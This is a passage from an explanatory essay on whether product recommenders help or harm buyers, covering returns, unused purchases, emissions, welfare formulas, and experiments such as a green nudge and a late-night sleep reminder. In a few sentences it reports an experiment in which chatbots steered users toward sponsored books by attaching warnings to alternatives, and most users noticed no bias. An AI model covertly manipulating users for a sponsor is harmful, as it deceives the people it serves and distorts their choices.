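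The return rate is also a poor measure of mistaken purchases. Some people order two sizes intending to return one, and retailers estimate that 9% of returns are fraudulent. Many mistaken purchases are never returned.

### Things people keep but don't want

The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns asked shoppers to pick the description that best fitted their habits. The largest group, 42%, chose the "Return Avoider", who keeps a disappointing product and complains later. Another option was for people who never return anything.

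These figures count people, so they don't measure the share of purchases that were unwanted. Someone who avoids returns may be happy with nearly everything she buys. But the figures do show that a low return rate is weak evidence of satisfaction. Baby boomers may return less because they choose better, or because more of them keep things they're unhappy with.

An unused product is much worse for the buyer than a mediocre one. A buyer of product B loses $5, whereas someone who never takes a $40 lamp out of its box loses the whole $40 unless she can sell it or give it to someone who wants it. The shop earns the same from both sales. Some products can be worth buying even if they are never used, such as a fire extinguisher or a spare charger.

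An ordinary sales log doesn't show whether customers still use a product, though shops could ask them. Connected devices and subscriptions are partial exceptions, because the company can see when someone last used them.

### Surveys of regret

More than half of adults have blamed an algorithm for a decision they regretted, according to a survey reported by Sandle (2026). The figure covers regretted decisions in general, and the article discusses recommendations of things to watch and read as well as things to buy. The figure counts anyone who has ever blamed an algorithm, whether once in ten years or every week.

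*Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports a survey by the company SmartCustomer in which some people regretted following AI shopping advice. Most consumers in the survey thought AI companies had at least some responsibility for the integrity of the sources behind product recommendations, but people can hold that opinion without having received bad advice.

A buyer's blame isn't evidence that a recommender caused the purchase, so the number of regretted purchases it caused could be higher or lower than the number of complaints. Suppose 100 people regret buying a recommended lamp and 60 of them blame the recommender. If 45 of the 60 would have bought the lamp anyway, the recommender caused only 15 of those purchases. It may also have caused some purchases by the 40 who don't blame it. In the experiment with sponsored books, most people whose chatbot was trying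 to persuade them reported no bias, so they would have had no reason to blame the chatbot if they later disliked the book.

Recommendations can also prevent purchases that people would have regretted. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,035 American adults by Envision Horizons. Among those who shop with AI, 50.9% had abandoned a purchase after an assistant raised concerns, and 12.1% said this happened often.

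If the concerns were sound, the assistants saved these people money, which a count of regretted purchases would miss. But the models in the book experiment steered people towards sponsored books partly by attaching warnings to other books. Some of the abandoned purchases may therefore have been good ones, and the shoppers may have bought something worse instead.

### Emissions and waste

Amazon reported emissions equivalent to more than 71 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2021, according to *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation* (Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites about 48 million tonnes for Chinese e-commerce in 2019 and a forecast of 105 million for 2025. For comparison, the Netherlands emitted 178 million tonnes in 2021.

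Recommendations account for an unknown part of these totals. An induced purchase adds the whole footprint of making and delivering a product, while a diverted purchase adds only the difference between the footprints of two products. That difference can be negative, for example if a recommended lamp lasts ten years and the buyer would otherwise have gone through three cheap ones.

Returns add transport and waste. The best-known estimates are old and second-hand. *The Smart Green Nudge* (von Zahn, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 source for more than 15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from transporting returns in the United States, and for more than five billion pounds of returned goods and packaging going to landfill. It also cites a 2021 source for the estimate that retailers resell only about half of what customers return, which would mean that a returned item has only about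 an even chance of replacing a newly made one.

Most of this damage falls on people who neither bought nor sold the product, so even a shop that closely monitored its customers' satisfaction would have no reason to take the damage into account.

#### Ranking by carbon footprint

A recommender could take emissions into account if it had the data. Shops rarely know the footprint of each product, so Kalisvaart and colleagues used recipes, whose footprints they could calculate from the ingredients. They trained nine standard recommendation algorithms on about 247,000 ratings of 5,600 recipes by 32,000 users. None of the algorithms favoured low-carbon recipes, which is unsurprising because users' ratings had no apparent relation to a recipe's footprint.

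The researchers then reordered each algorithm's recommendations using a score that combined predicted liking with "greenness", which is higher for recipes with smaller footprints. A simple score of this kind is

score = (1 − w) × predicted rating + w × greenness

Suppose, with invented figures on a five-point scale, that a beef stew has a predicted rating of 4.6 and a greenness of 1, while a lentil stew has 4.5 and 4. If w, the weight on greenness, is 0, the beef stew ranks first. If w is 0.1, the lentil stew ranks first, with a score of 4.45 against 4.24, though its predicted rating is only 0.1 lower. Kalisvaart and colleagues found that, for all nine algorithms, a small loss of accuracy made the recommendations substantially greener.

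The accuracy test used ratings that people had already given, so we don't know whether anyone would have cooked the lentils. A shop would need footprint data for every product to use the method, but the ranking itself would be no harder than the price weighting Fliggy used for travel insurance. The method would help most with diverted purchases. If a recommendation induces someone to buy a lamp she doesn't need, a greener lamp reduces the extra emissions but doesn't remove them.

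### A ledger for 1,000 sales

These costs are hard to add up because shops don't observe the most important ones, and because only the difference from what would otherwise have happened counts. Suppose a recommender causes a shop to sell 1,000 more units of the products it recommends, at $40 each. Of these sales, 600 are induced and 400 are diverted from other products.

| | Number | Gain or loss each | Total | Basis |
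|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and used | 707 | +$10 | +$7,070 | Gain assumed; number is the remainder |
| Kept but unused | 100 | −$40 | −$4,000 | Number and total loss of value assumed |
| Returned | 193 | −$3 | −$579 | Rate from the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, for all online sales; 10 minutes is the time shoppers expect; $18 an hour assumed |
| Interest and late fees | 80 | −$5 | −$400 | Assumed |
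| Gain that diverted buyers gave up | 400 | −$2 | −$800 | Assumed |
| **Buyers' total** | | | **+$1,291** | |

The last cost is based on the assumption that the diverted buyers would have been $2 better off on average with their alternative purchases, after allowing for returns and unused items. Buyers as a group gain about $1.29 per sale.

Only the return rate and the 10 minutes come from sources, and neither figure is specific to recommended products. The next table shows how much each main assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, for buyers to lose overall.

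| Assumption | In the ledger | Buyers lose overall if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Items kept but unused | 100 | 126 or more |
| Average gain from an item that the buyer uses | $10 | below about $8.20 |
| Average gain from the alternative to a diverted purchase | $2 | above about $5.20 |
| Time per return | 10 minutes | above about 32 minutes |
| Interest and fees per affected purchase | $5 | above about $21 |

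The buyers' total depends most on how many items go unused. Each item that moves from the first row of the ledger to the second costs buyers $50, because they miss the $10 gain and lose the $40 price. A rise in unused items from 10% to 13% of sales is enough to make the total negative. A shop that looked only at sales and returns couldn't tell which of those percentages was right.

The value of the alternative can also change whether buyers gain or lose overall. If the diverted buyers would otherwise have bought a product that gained them $6, the recommendations leave buyers as a group worse off. If they would otherwise have made an impulse purchase that lost them $5, the recommendations spare them that loss, and buyers' total gain rises to $4,091. The number of diverted purchases matters less here. With alternatives that gained them $2 each, buyers would still gain $91 even if all 1,000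 purchases were diverted.

The shop's extra profit is much more certain than the buyers' gain. If the shop makes $12 on every $40 sale, handling a return costs it $18, and customers would have returned the alternatives at the same rate, the recommender brings it 484 more sales that customers keep and 116 more returns, for an extra profit of $3,720. If 200 items went unused instead of 100, the buyers' gain of $1,291 would become a loss of $3,709, but the shop's extra profit would be the same.

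Emissions are an additional cost. If those from each of the 600 induced purchases do a little over $2 of damage to other people, that damage alone cancels the buyers' gain.

### Reducing returns at a fashion retailer

A fall in returns helps a shop but may not help buyers, as the ledger shows. If someone keeps a coat she would have returned, she is $13 better off if she wears it and $37 worse off if she leaves it unworn in the wardrobe.

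*Smart Green Nudging* (von Zahn, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 117,304 participants, run with a large European fashion retailer. A "green nudge", a message about the environmental damage that returns cause, reduced returns by 2.6% without reducing sales.

According to the working paper by von Zahn and colleagues, half the desktop visitors to the retailer's German site over seven weeks saw a message whenever they opened their baskets. It told them that returns harm the environment and that considerate shopping can help. After paying, they saw a second message that repeated the point and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, their commitment to returning less.

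The first message could lead someone to check her size or decide against a coat she was unsure about. The second came too late to improve the choice, so it probably worked mainly by making people reluctant to send things back. The experiment didn't test the two messages separately because the retailer wanted a combination that would show results quickly, so we can't tell how much of the 2.6% came from better choices and how much from people keeping clothes out of guilt.

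A 2.6% reduction means 5 fewer returns in the ledger. Buyers gain $65 if they use all 5 items and lose $185 if they use none. The shop gains $150 either way.

The nudge may also have backfired on some customers. In the working paper's analysis of 49,600 buyers, the value of returns fell by 3.8% overall but rose by 45% in Middle Franconia, a region of Bavaria. The regional result was based on only about 1,000 buyers and was statistically significant only by a lenient test. Germany has 96 such regions, and nine or ten would pass that test by chance even if the nudge had no effect anywhere.

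The "smart" part of the method is a model that predicts how each customer will respond to the nudge and selects who sees it. Von Zahn and colleagues estimate from the experiment's data that this targeting would roughly double the reduction in returns. In the working paper, the model was designed to maximise the retailer's profit and would have shown the nudge to about 95% of customers. A model with this objective would not exclude people who respond by keeping things they don't want, since they are profitable too.

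Helping people choose better before they buy avoids this problem. The Hague University of Applied Sciences describes a project with BBB Cycling, which sells cycling clothes and accessories. The project explored extra product information, virtual fitting rooms and short questions that prompt shoppers to reflect before buying. The researchers think impulsive buying and regret play a much larger part in returns than many businesses realise. They report that some of these measures can lower the return rate, especially when they suit the individual shopper, but the university's article gives no figures.

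A reflection question may also lower sales, because some people will close the page in response. A shop that ranks products by expected profit will count this against the question, even when buyers would have regretted the lost purchases.

### Who bears the losses

The ledger adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. The 100 unused items could belong to 100 people who each lost $40, or to 10 people who each lost $400. The total loss is the same, but the second case is much more serious, and there are reasons to think recommenders could cause it.

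Compulsive buyers repeatedly fail to resist buying things even though it harms them. A recommender can encourage this without detecting the compulsion. If a compulsive buyer placed 50 orders last month, the scoring model will predict that she is likely to buy again, and it will have far more examples of what she responds to than it has for someone who placed one. In the model of temptation by Anwar and colleagues, she gives little weight to lasting value when she chooses, so she buys tempting products and the system learns to show them to her. The shop will eventually notice the cost if she returns most of them, but if she hides the parcels unopened, she remains one of its best customers.

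The same mistaken purchase does more harm to a buyer who is in debt. Wasting $40 may cause that buyer to miss an electricity bill and owe a late fee, while another buyer may only have to choose a cheaper dinner out. Returning the item is also less likely to undo the harm, because a refund that arrives two weeks later doesn't help pay a bill due on Friday. Pressure messages may add to the harm by leaving less time to check a bank balance before paying.

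When a child chooses a purchase, someone else often pays for it. Suppose a child spends $10 on a costume for a game character, using a card that her father saved on the tablet. She would have given up only $2 of her pocket money for it. The family is $8 worse off, and the platform records a $10 sale. The sale isn't evidence that she thought the costume was worth $10, because the price played no part in her decision. The loot box ban in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would deal with one version of this problem.

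A shop that wanted to protect these customers could look for signs such as a run of declined cards or dozens of orders in a month. It could then stop showing these customers recommendations, or show them fewer at night. But frequent buyers contribute a great deal to sales, so the change would probably fail an A/B test.

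## What a measure of buyer welfare would have to capture

A shop that wanted to know whether its recommender was good for buyers would need a figure to set beside its sales. Economists have a standard one, which they estimate from people's choices. McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, sets out the version for someone who picks one option from several. In its simplest form, it is

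surplus = (1/α) × ln Σ exp(Vj)

- j stands for each option in turn, including buying nothing.
- Vj is the average decision utility of option j, after allowing for its price.
- exp(Vj) is the number e, about 2.72, to the power of Vj.
- Σ means adding these up over all the options, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- α is the utility of one extra dollar. Dividing by it turns the result into dollars.

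Suppose a shop offers one product, and α is 1, so a unit of utility is worth a dollar. V is 1 for the product and 0 for buying nothing. Then exp(1) + exp(0) is 3.72, and its logarithm is 1.31. If the shop offered nothing, the sum would be 1 and its logarithm 0, so offering the product makes people $1.31 better off on average.

The answer is more than $1 because V is an average. Some people like the product more than average and some less, and those who expect to lose by buying it don't buy it. The share who buy, P, is exp(1)/3.72, or 73%.

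A recommender usually changes which products people look at without changing the products themselves. *Measuring Consumer-Welfare Changes When Platforms Change their Lists of Search Results* (Martin, 2020) shows how to value such a change without a model of how people search. The method uses demand curves to add up the value of the products people consider under each list, then takes the difference. Applied to Expedia's hotel data, it gave an average loss of $8.11 from replacing the site's own ranking with a random order, and $23.87 from removing the top five hotels.

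Martin also explains why this takes an experiment. Suppose most people look only at the first page of Amazon's results. Amazon may be showing its own products to careless shoppers, or careful shoppers may be stopping there because that page has the best products. The sales records could look the same in both cases. If Amazon changed the list at random, only the careful shoppers would start looking further down.

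### Correcting for mistaken choices

The formula treats every choice as correct. Leggett (2002), in *Environmental Valuation with Imperfect Information The Case of the Random Utility Model*, derived a different measure for people who misjudge environmental quality when they choose and find out the truth from experience. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, explains how to do such calculations more generally, for example to assess damages for false advertising. The correction adds a second term:

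corrected surplus = (1/α) ln Σ exp(Vj) + (1/α) Σ Pj (V\*j − Vj)

V\* is experienced utility, and Pj is the chance that a person chooses option j. The new term is the gap between what people expected from each option and what they got, weighted by how many of them chose that option.

In the example above, suppose the product's V\* is −1. People choose it as though it were worth $1 more than its price, so 73% of them buy it, and each buyer gets $2 less than expected. The correction is 0.73 × −2, or −$1.46. Measured surplus is still $1.31, but corrected surplus is −$0.15, which means buyers would be slightly better off if the shop sold nothing.

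The next table adds two variations.

| | V | V\* | Share who buy | Measured surplus | Corrected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers judge the product correctly | 1 | 1 | 73% | $1.31 | $1.31 |
| Buyers overrate it | 1 | −1 | 73% | $1.31 | −$0.15 |
| The shop makes it more tempting | 2 | −1 | 88% | $2.13 | −$0.52 |
| Buyers learn the truth first | −1 | −1 | 27% | $0.31 | $0.31 |

In the third row, a better photograph or a more persuasive chatbot has raised V without improving the product. Sales and measured surplus go up, but buyers lose another 37 cents each on average. In the last row, people know what they are getting, so only the minority who really like the product buy it. Not knowing costs people 46 cents, the difference between this row and the second.

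All these figures rest on the assumption that differences in taste last. Someone who buys on a whim that has passed by the time the parcel arrives doesn't get the extra enjoyment included in the formula. If every departure from the average were a whim, the 73% of people who buy the overrated product would lose a dollar each, and the average result would be −$0.73 instead of −$0.15. McFadden points out that whims are hard to separate from real differences between people without seeing several choices by the same person.

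#### Where the second value could come from

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of V\*, and some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. False beliefs about a product are among the easiest. Suppose a shop advertises ten hours of battery life for a laptop that has six. If people's choices between laptops imply that they will pay $3 for each extra hour, buyers who believed the advertisement got $12 less value than they expected. The shop could calculate this from its own data.

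McFadden gives health insurance as an example. People's choices between policies reveal how large they expect their medical bills to be, and other records show how large such bills tend to be. An economist can replace the expected bills with the real ones, leave the rest of people's preferences unchanged, and calculate what their misjudgement cost them.

Buyer welfare is harder to measure when choices reflect habit, addiction or preferences that change from day to day, because no single fact about the product would correct the choice. McFadden warns that in such cases there may be no stable decision utility and no reliable way to recover experienced utility from market data.

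### What else the measure needs

The measure has to include what the buyer would have done without the recommendation, even with a perfect V\* for the product they bought. They might have bought from another shop, whose sales the first shop's records don't cover.

The measure also has to cover a long enough period. Say a subscription is worth $5 more than it costs in the first month, while it is new, and $3 less in every month after that. The subscriber is $5 ahead after one month, $1 behind after three and $28 behind after a year. The period needed depends on the product, from perhaps a few weeks for a novel to possibly years for a mattress.

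The measure also needs a rule for changed tastes. A shopper may value a $40 scarf at $25, then at $55 after months of seeing similar scarves. If she then buys it, she loses $15 by her old tastes and gains $15 by her new ones. Advertising raises the same problem. *The Effects of Banning Advertising on Demand, Supply and Welfare*, a study of the potato chip market by Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell, considered two possibilities: that people value advertising as part of the product, or that it distorts their choices. Whether a ban would help consumers depended on which view the policymaker took. A company could at least report its results by both the old and the new tastes, and be much more confident when the two results agreed.

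Comparing two groups of customers misses a price rise that affects both. To detect one, a marketplace could introduce a new recommender in some randomly chosen product categories but not others, and see whether sellers there raised their prices. Multiplying the increase by the number of sales would not fully measure the effect on buyers, because, as Martin notes, a higher price can lead people to search more and find something better.

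A total in dollars also counts everyone's dollars equally. If one buyer gains $10 and another loses $8, the total is a gain of $2. But if the second buyer is poor enough that a dollar matters three times as much to her as to the first, the weighted total is a loss of $14. Dividing by each person's α removes this difference in how much a dollar matters, so a measure in dollars should come with a breakdown by income or debt. Emissions and waste also need their own entry.

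Some people would also count being deceived as a harm in itself, even for the shoppers in the coat example who were delighted with the coat that a false stock notice led them to buy. A speaker on consumer protection at an FTC (2018) economics symposium acknowledged that economists had still not defined consumer injury well, and described consumer protection as policing practices that distort how consumers make decisions. That description would cover the false notice even if the coat was a bargain.

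It is probably better to require honesty than to deduct an amount from the measure for each lie. If the deduction were $2, a shop could lie and still raise its score whenever the sale gained the buyer $3. If the lies were about stock, other shoppers would also learn to ignore stock notices, including true ones that could have helped them.

### Signals that a shop could use

No shop can observe V\*, but several kinds of data give some evidence about it. Each is incomplete, and a company under pressure to show better results could improve most of these measures without helping buyers.

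| Signal | What it misses | How a shop could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Unwanted products that people keep | Charge for returns or make them slow |
| Repeat purchases | Products people buy once; why they came back | Hand out vouchers or make subscriptions hard to cancel |
| Delayed surveys | People who don't reply; better products they never saw | Ask on the day of delivery, while the product is new |
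| Keep-or-cash offers | What else the buyer could have bought | Offer very little cash |
| A group shown no recommendations | Value after use; price rises that affect everyone | Give the group a deliberately poor page |

A shop already records returns and repeat purchases, but delayed surveys better measure what a product is worth to buyers after use. Three months after delivery, a shop could ask a random sample of buyers whether they still use the product and whether they would buy it again. In the invented ledger of 1,000 sales, buyers as a group began to lose money when the share of unused products rose from 10% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large between two versions of a recommender, a shop would need only about 1,800 replies for each.

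The replies would be biased, because people with a complaint may be more likely to reply. If they are three times as likely to reply as everyone else, a true complaint rate of 10% will appear as 25%. The bias matters less when comparing two recommenders, as long as it is similar in both groups.

#### Paying people to give things up

A keep-or-cash offer measures in dollars what a product is worth to its buyer, which a survey answer does not. Suppose a shop goes back to the buyers of a $40 lamp after three months and offers each of them $20, $30 or $39, chosen at random, to give it up. If 10% accept at $20, 25% at $30 and 60% at $39, then about a quarter of buyers value the lamp at less than $30, and about 60% value it at less than they paid.

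The offers have to stay below the shop's price of $40, because at or above that even a happy customer could take the cash and buy a new lamp. They also have to be high enough for the shop to learn more than it could from the $1 offer in the experiment with sponsored books. People often want more money to part with something than they would have paid to get it, so the method may make purchases look better than they were.

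#### Comparing with no recommendations

To learn what customers would have bought without recommendations, a shop needs a comparison group that doesn't see them. The comparison works best when combined with another signal, such as a survey. If the shop asks both groups about everything they bought in a given month, including from competitors, it can compare the value of the two sets of purchases. Without the survey, it knows only that one group bought more from it.

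Such experiments can run for years. The FTC's *Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data Driven Economy* lists a nine-year experiment on online advertising and consumer welfare. The obstacle for a shop is more likely to be the sales it expects to lose from the group that sees no recommendations than the time the experiment takes.

### Recommenders that aim for value

With an estimate of buyers' gains, a shop could add them to its ranking:

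score = expected profit + w × expected gain to the buyer

In the example of two products at the same price, product A brought the shop $1,000 per thousand displays and its buyers another $1,000, while product B brought the shop $1,920 and cost its buyers $800. A ranks first if w is more than about 0.51, which means the shop counts a dollar of its buyers' money as slightly more than half a dollar of its own.

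The hard part is estimating the gain. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) try to infer it from behaviour. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) explains that their approach combines engagement signals with a hidden variable for whether the person values the item.

A shop might do something similar as follows. Suppose surveys show that buyers value 80% of their purchases, and that they return 5% of those and 50% of the others. If a buyer keeps a product, the chance that she values it rises from 80% to 88%. Suppose also that 30% of people who value a product go on to buy an accessory for it, against 5% of those who don't. If she keeps the product and buys an accessory, the chance is 98%. (This assumes that the two signals are otherwise unrelated.)

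Besbes and colleagues point out that the approach measures whether people value something, but not how much. A $40 lamp worth $41 to its buyer would count the same as one worth $80. The estimates also go out of date if the shop changes its returns policy, because keeping a product then means something different.

#### Looking for things people love

Another approach, from Besbes and colleagues, improves value without measuring it. In their model, a platform shows a person two items on each visit, and she takes the one she prefers or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, and their average value is zero. If one person in ten is a fan, for example, fans value them at 9.

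| | Chance that she takes something | Average value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, shown two popular items | 84% | 1.9 |
| A fan, shown two niche items | over 99.9% | 9.7 |
| Anyone else, shown one of each | 76% | 1.4 |

When the platform finds a fan, she gets about five times as much benefit from each visit. But engagement rises by only 16 percentage points, because she can't take more than one item however much she likes it. Trying the mixture on anyone else lowers engagement by 9 points, so if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never look for them.

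The alternative is to start everyone on one item of each kind and watch what they pick. If someone's choices suggest she is less likely than average to be a fan, the platform goes back to showing her popular items. When fans are very rare and the platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, this policy raises value by 53.4% and lowers engagement by 0.12%. If the platform cares only about the current visit, value rises by 29.3% but engagement falls by 10.6%. Value also rose substantially, with little loss of engagement, in simulations where the platform knew less about people's tastes.

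This is encouraging, because a platform could adopt the policy while giving up almost nothing. But the model assumes that people always choose what is best for them, so the policy corrects a failure to explore and does nothing about temptation. A shop that adopted it would find the customers who love obscure board games, but it would also find those who buy them compulsively.

#### When to recommend nothing

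*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes a recommender for outings that makes no suggestion when there is too little confidence that it would help. The recommender subtracts the burden of the journey from the enjoyment of the activity, because time spent travelling can't be recovered. Under one of its two rules, it can recommend an outing only if the person is likely enough to be better off. The other rule allows a recommendation only if her expected regret, meaning how far the outing falls short of her best alternative, is small enough.

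Suppose a restaurant across town has a 70% chance of giving someone an evening worth $40 and a 30% chance of one worth $5, and getting there costs her $12. She ends up $28 ahead or $7 behind. A café round the corner would leave her $25 ahead for certain. The restaurant passes the first rule if that rule requires a 60% chance of coming out ahead. But she has a 30% chance of being $32 worse off than at the café, so her expected regret is $9.60. The restaurant would fail the second rule if the limit on expected regret were $5.

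The first rule ignores the size of a loss, so it could allow a recommendation with a 90% chance of gaining $1 and a 10% chance of losing $100. The second rule, as Uğurel and Yabe formally define it, compares the recommendation with the best option anywhere in the city. The person might never have found that option on her own, so the rule could block a recommendation that would have helped her.

Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe the evening a real traveller would have had without the recommendation. A real company would have to estimate both evenings. In shopping, the closest equivalents to the journey are goods that buyers can't return, such as concert tickets and food, and the time spent returning other goods.

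### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Adding a message about people's welfare is easier than changing what a recommender maximises. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a trial of such messages on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

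Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time on it overall. Total use was still about 1% higher six weeks later, and late-night use was 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

About 18% of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the boost reached roughly one person in six. If it affected only those people, their late-night use must have nearly doubled, which is a large effect for one video of under thirty seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

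#### How the system learned from the campaign

Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that, before the campaign, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked videos about celebrities and so rarely showed them any. Those users then had few chances to show their interest, and the error persisted.

When these users watched the celebrity videos that the boost had put in their feeds, the system treated this as information about their tastes, as it does with any other video. After the campaign, it showed them more of what celebrity fans tend to like. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than of the other group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for books fell by 2.4%. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment.

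A memorable video might have kept people up for a night or two, but it would not obviously lead the system to recommend more games two months later. The reminders could also have worked as advertisements for celebrities, or made people fonder of the app. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't select, did not change, which is evidence against greater fondness for the app. Users also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this increase to better matching, but acknowledge that they can't completely rule out the other explanations.

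One piece of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system had the most to learn about those users. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

Still, the rise in viewing was measured in a large randomised experiment, and the result holds even if the explanation is wrong. The system ranked videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares throughout, and the campaign changed the scores of a few videos but not that objective. The platform could perhaps have kept people's responses to the reminders out of the training data, but it would still have learned from whatever they watched next.

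A shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks a popular designer to record a message about buying fewer clothes and puts the message at the top of the page for heavy spenders. If they watch to the end, a recommender trained on their behaviour may count this as interest in the designer and recommend her coats.

### Who decides what is good for buyers

Luo and colleagues measured time on the app but not how people slept or felt. If the system had been misjudging users' tastes, the new feed may have suited them better. The platform had decided that users awake at 3 a.m. ought to be asleep, although some of them work nights and others may have been enjoying themselves.

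Any measure that uses V\* is open to the same objection. A company that ranks products by what it thinks people will be glad of, rather than by what they choose, substitutes its judgement for theirs.

McFadden's discussion gives the objection some support. Adults who know what they are buying, and can insure themselves against bad luck, can reasonably bear the results. If they expect compensation whenever a purchase turns out badly, they may choose less carefully. But McFadden thinks that intervention may be appropriate when people are poorly informed, can't manage the risks or can't look after their own interests. Someone choosing from 16 products that a company has picked for her, using data she has never seen, is not well informed in this sense.

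A shop also has to make a judgement, because it must put something first. Ranking by purchases doesn't fully defer to customers, since what they buy depends on what the shop has been showing them, and ranking by margin doesn't defer to them at all.

A measure of buyer welfare can use buyers' own judgement of value. For example, a shop could ask people after three months whether they would buy the same lamp again, and rank lamps by the answers. Those judgements can also be wrong, since somebody may regret a wonderful holiday on the day the credit card bill arrives, or praise a bad sofa to avoid admitting a mistake. Earlier buyers' tastes may also differ from those of a new shopper. Even so, their answers draw on months of living with the lamp, experience that a shopper looking at a photograph lacks.

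Correcting a buyer's factual mistake is less intrusive than correcting her tastes. If she searches for cabin luggage, a shop can justify moving down a suitcase that most airlines won't allow in the cabin, since she would agree as soon as she measured it. It would be much harder to justify deciding that she would be happier with fewer shoes. For tastes, the shop could let her choose how products are ranked, for example by price or by how satisfied earlier buyers were after three months.

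A more serious worry is that a self-interested company, if free to define value as it likes, may choose a definition under which its most profitable products appear to make buyers happiest, and nobody outside could check. Surveys and keep-or-cash tests are safer than a private formula because an auditor can repeat them with a fresh sample of buyers.
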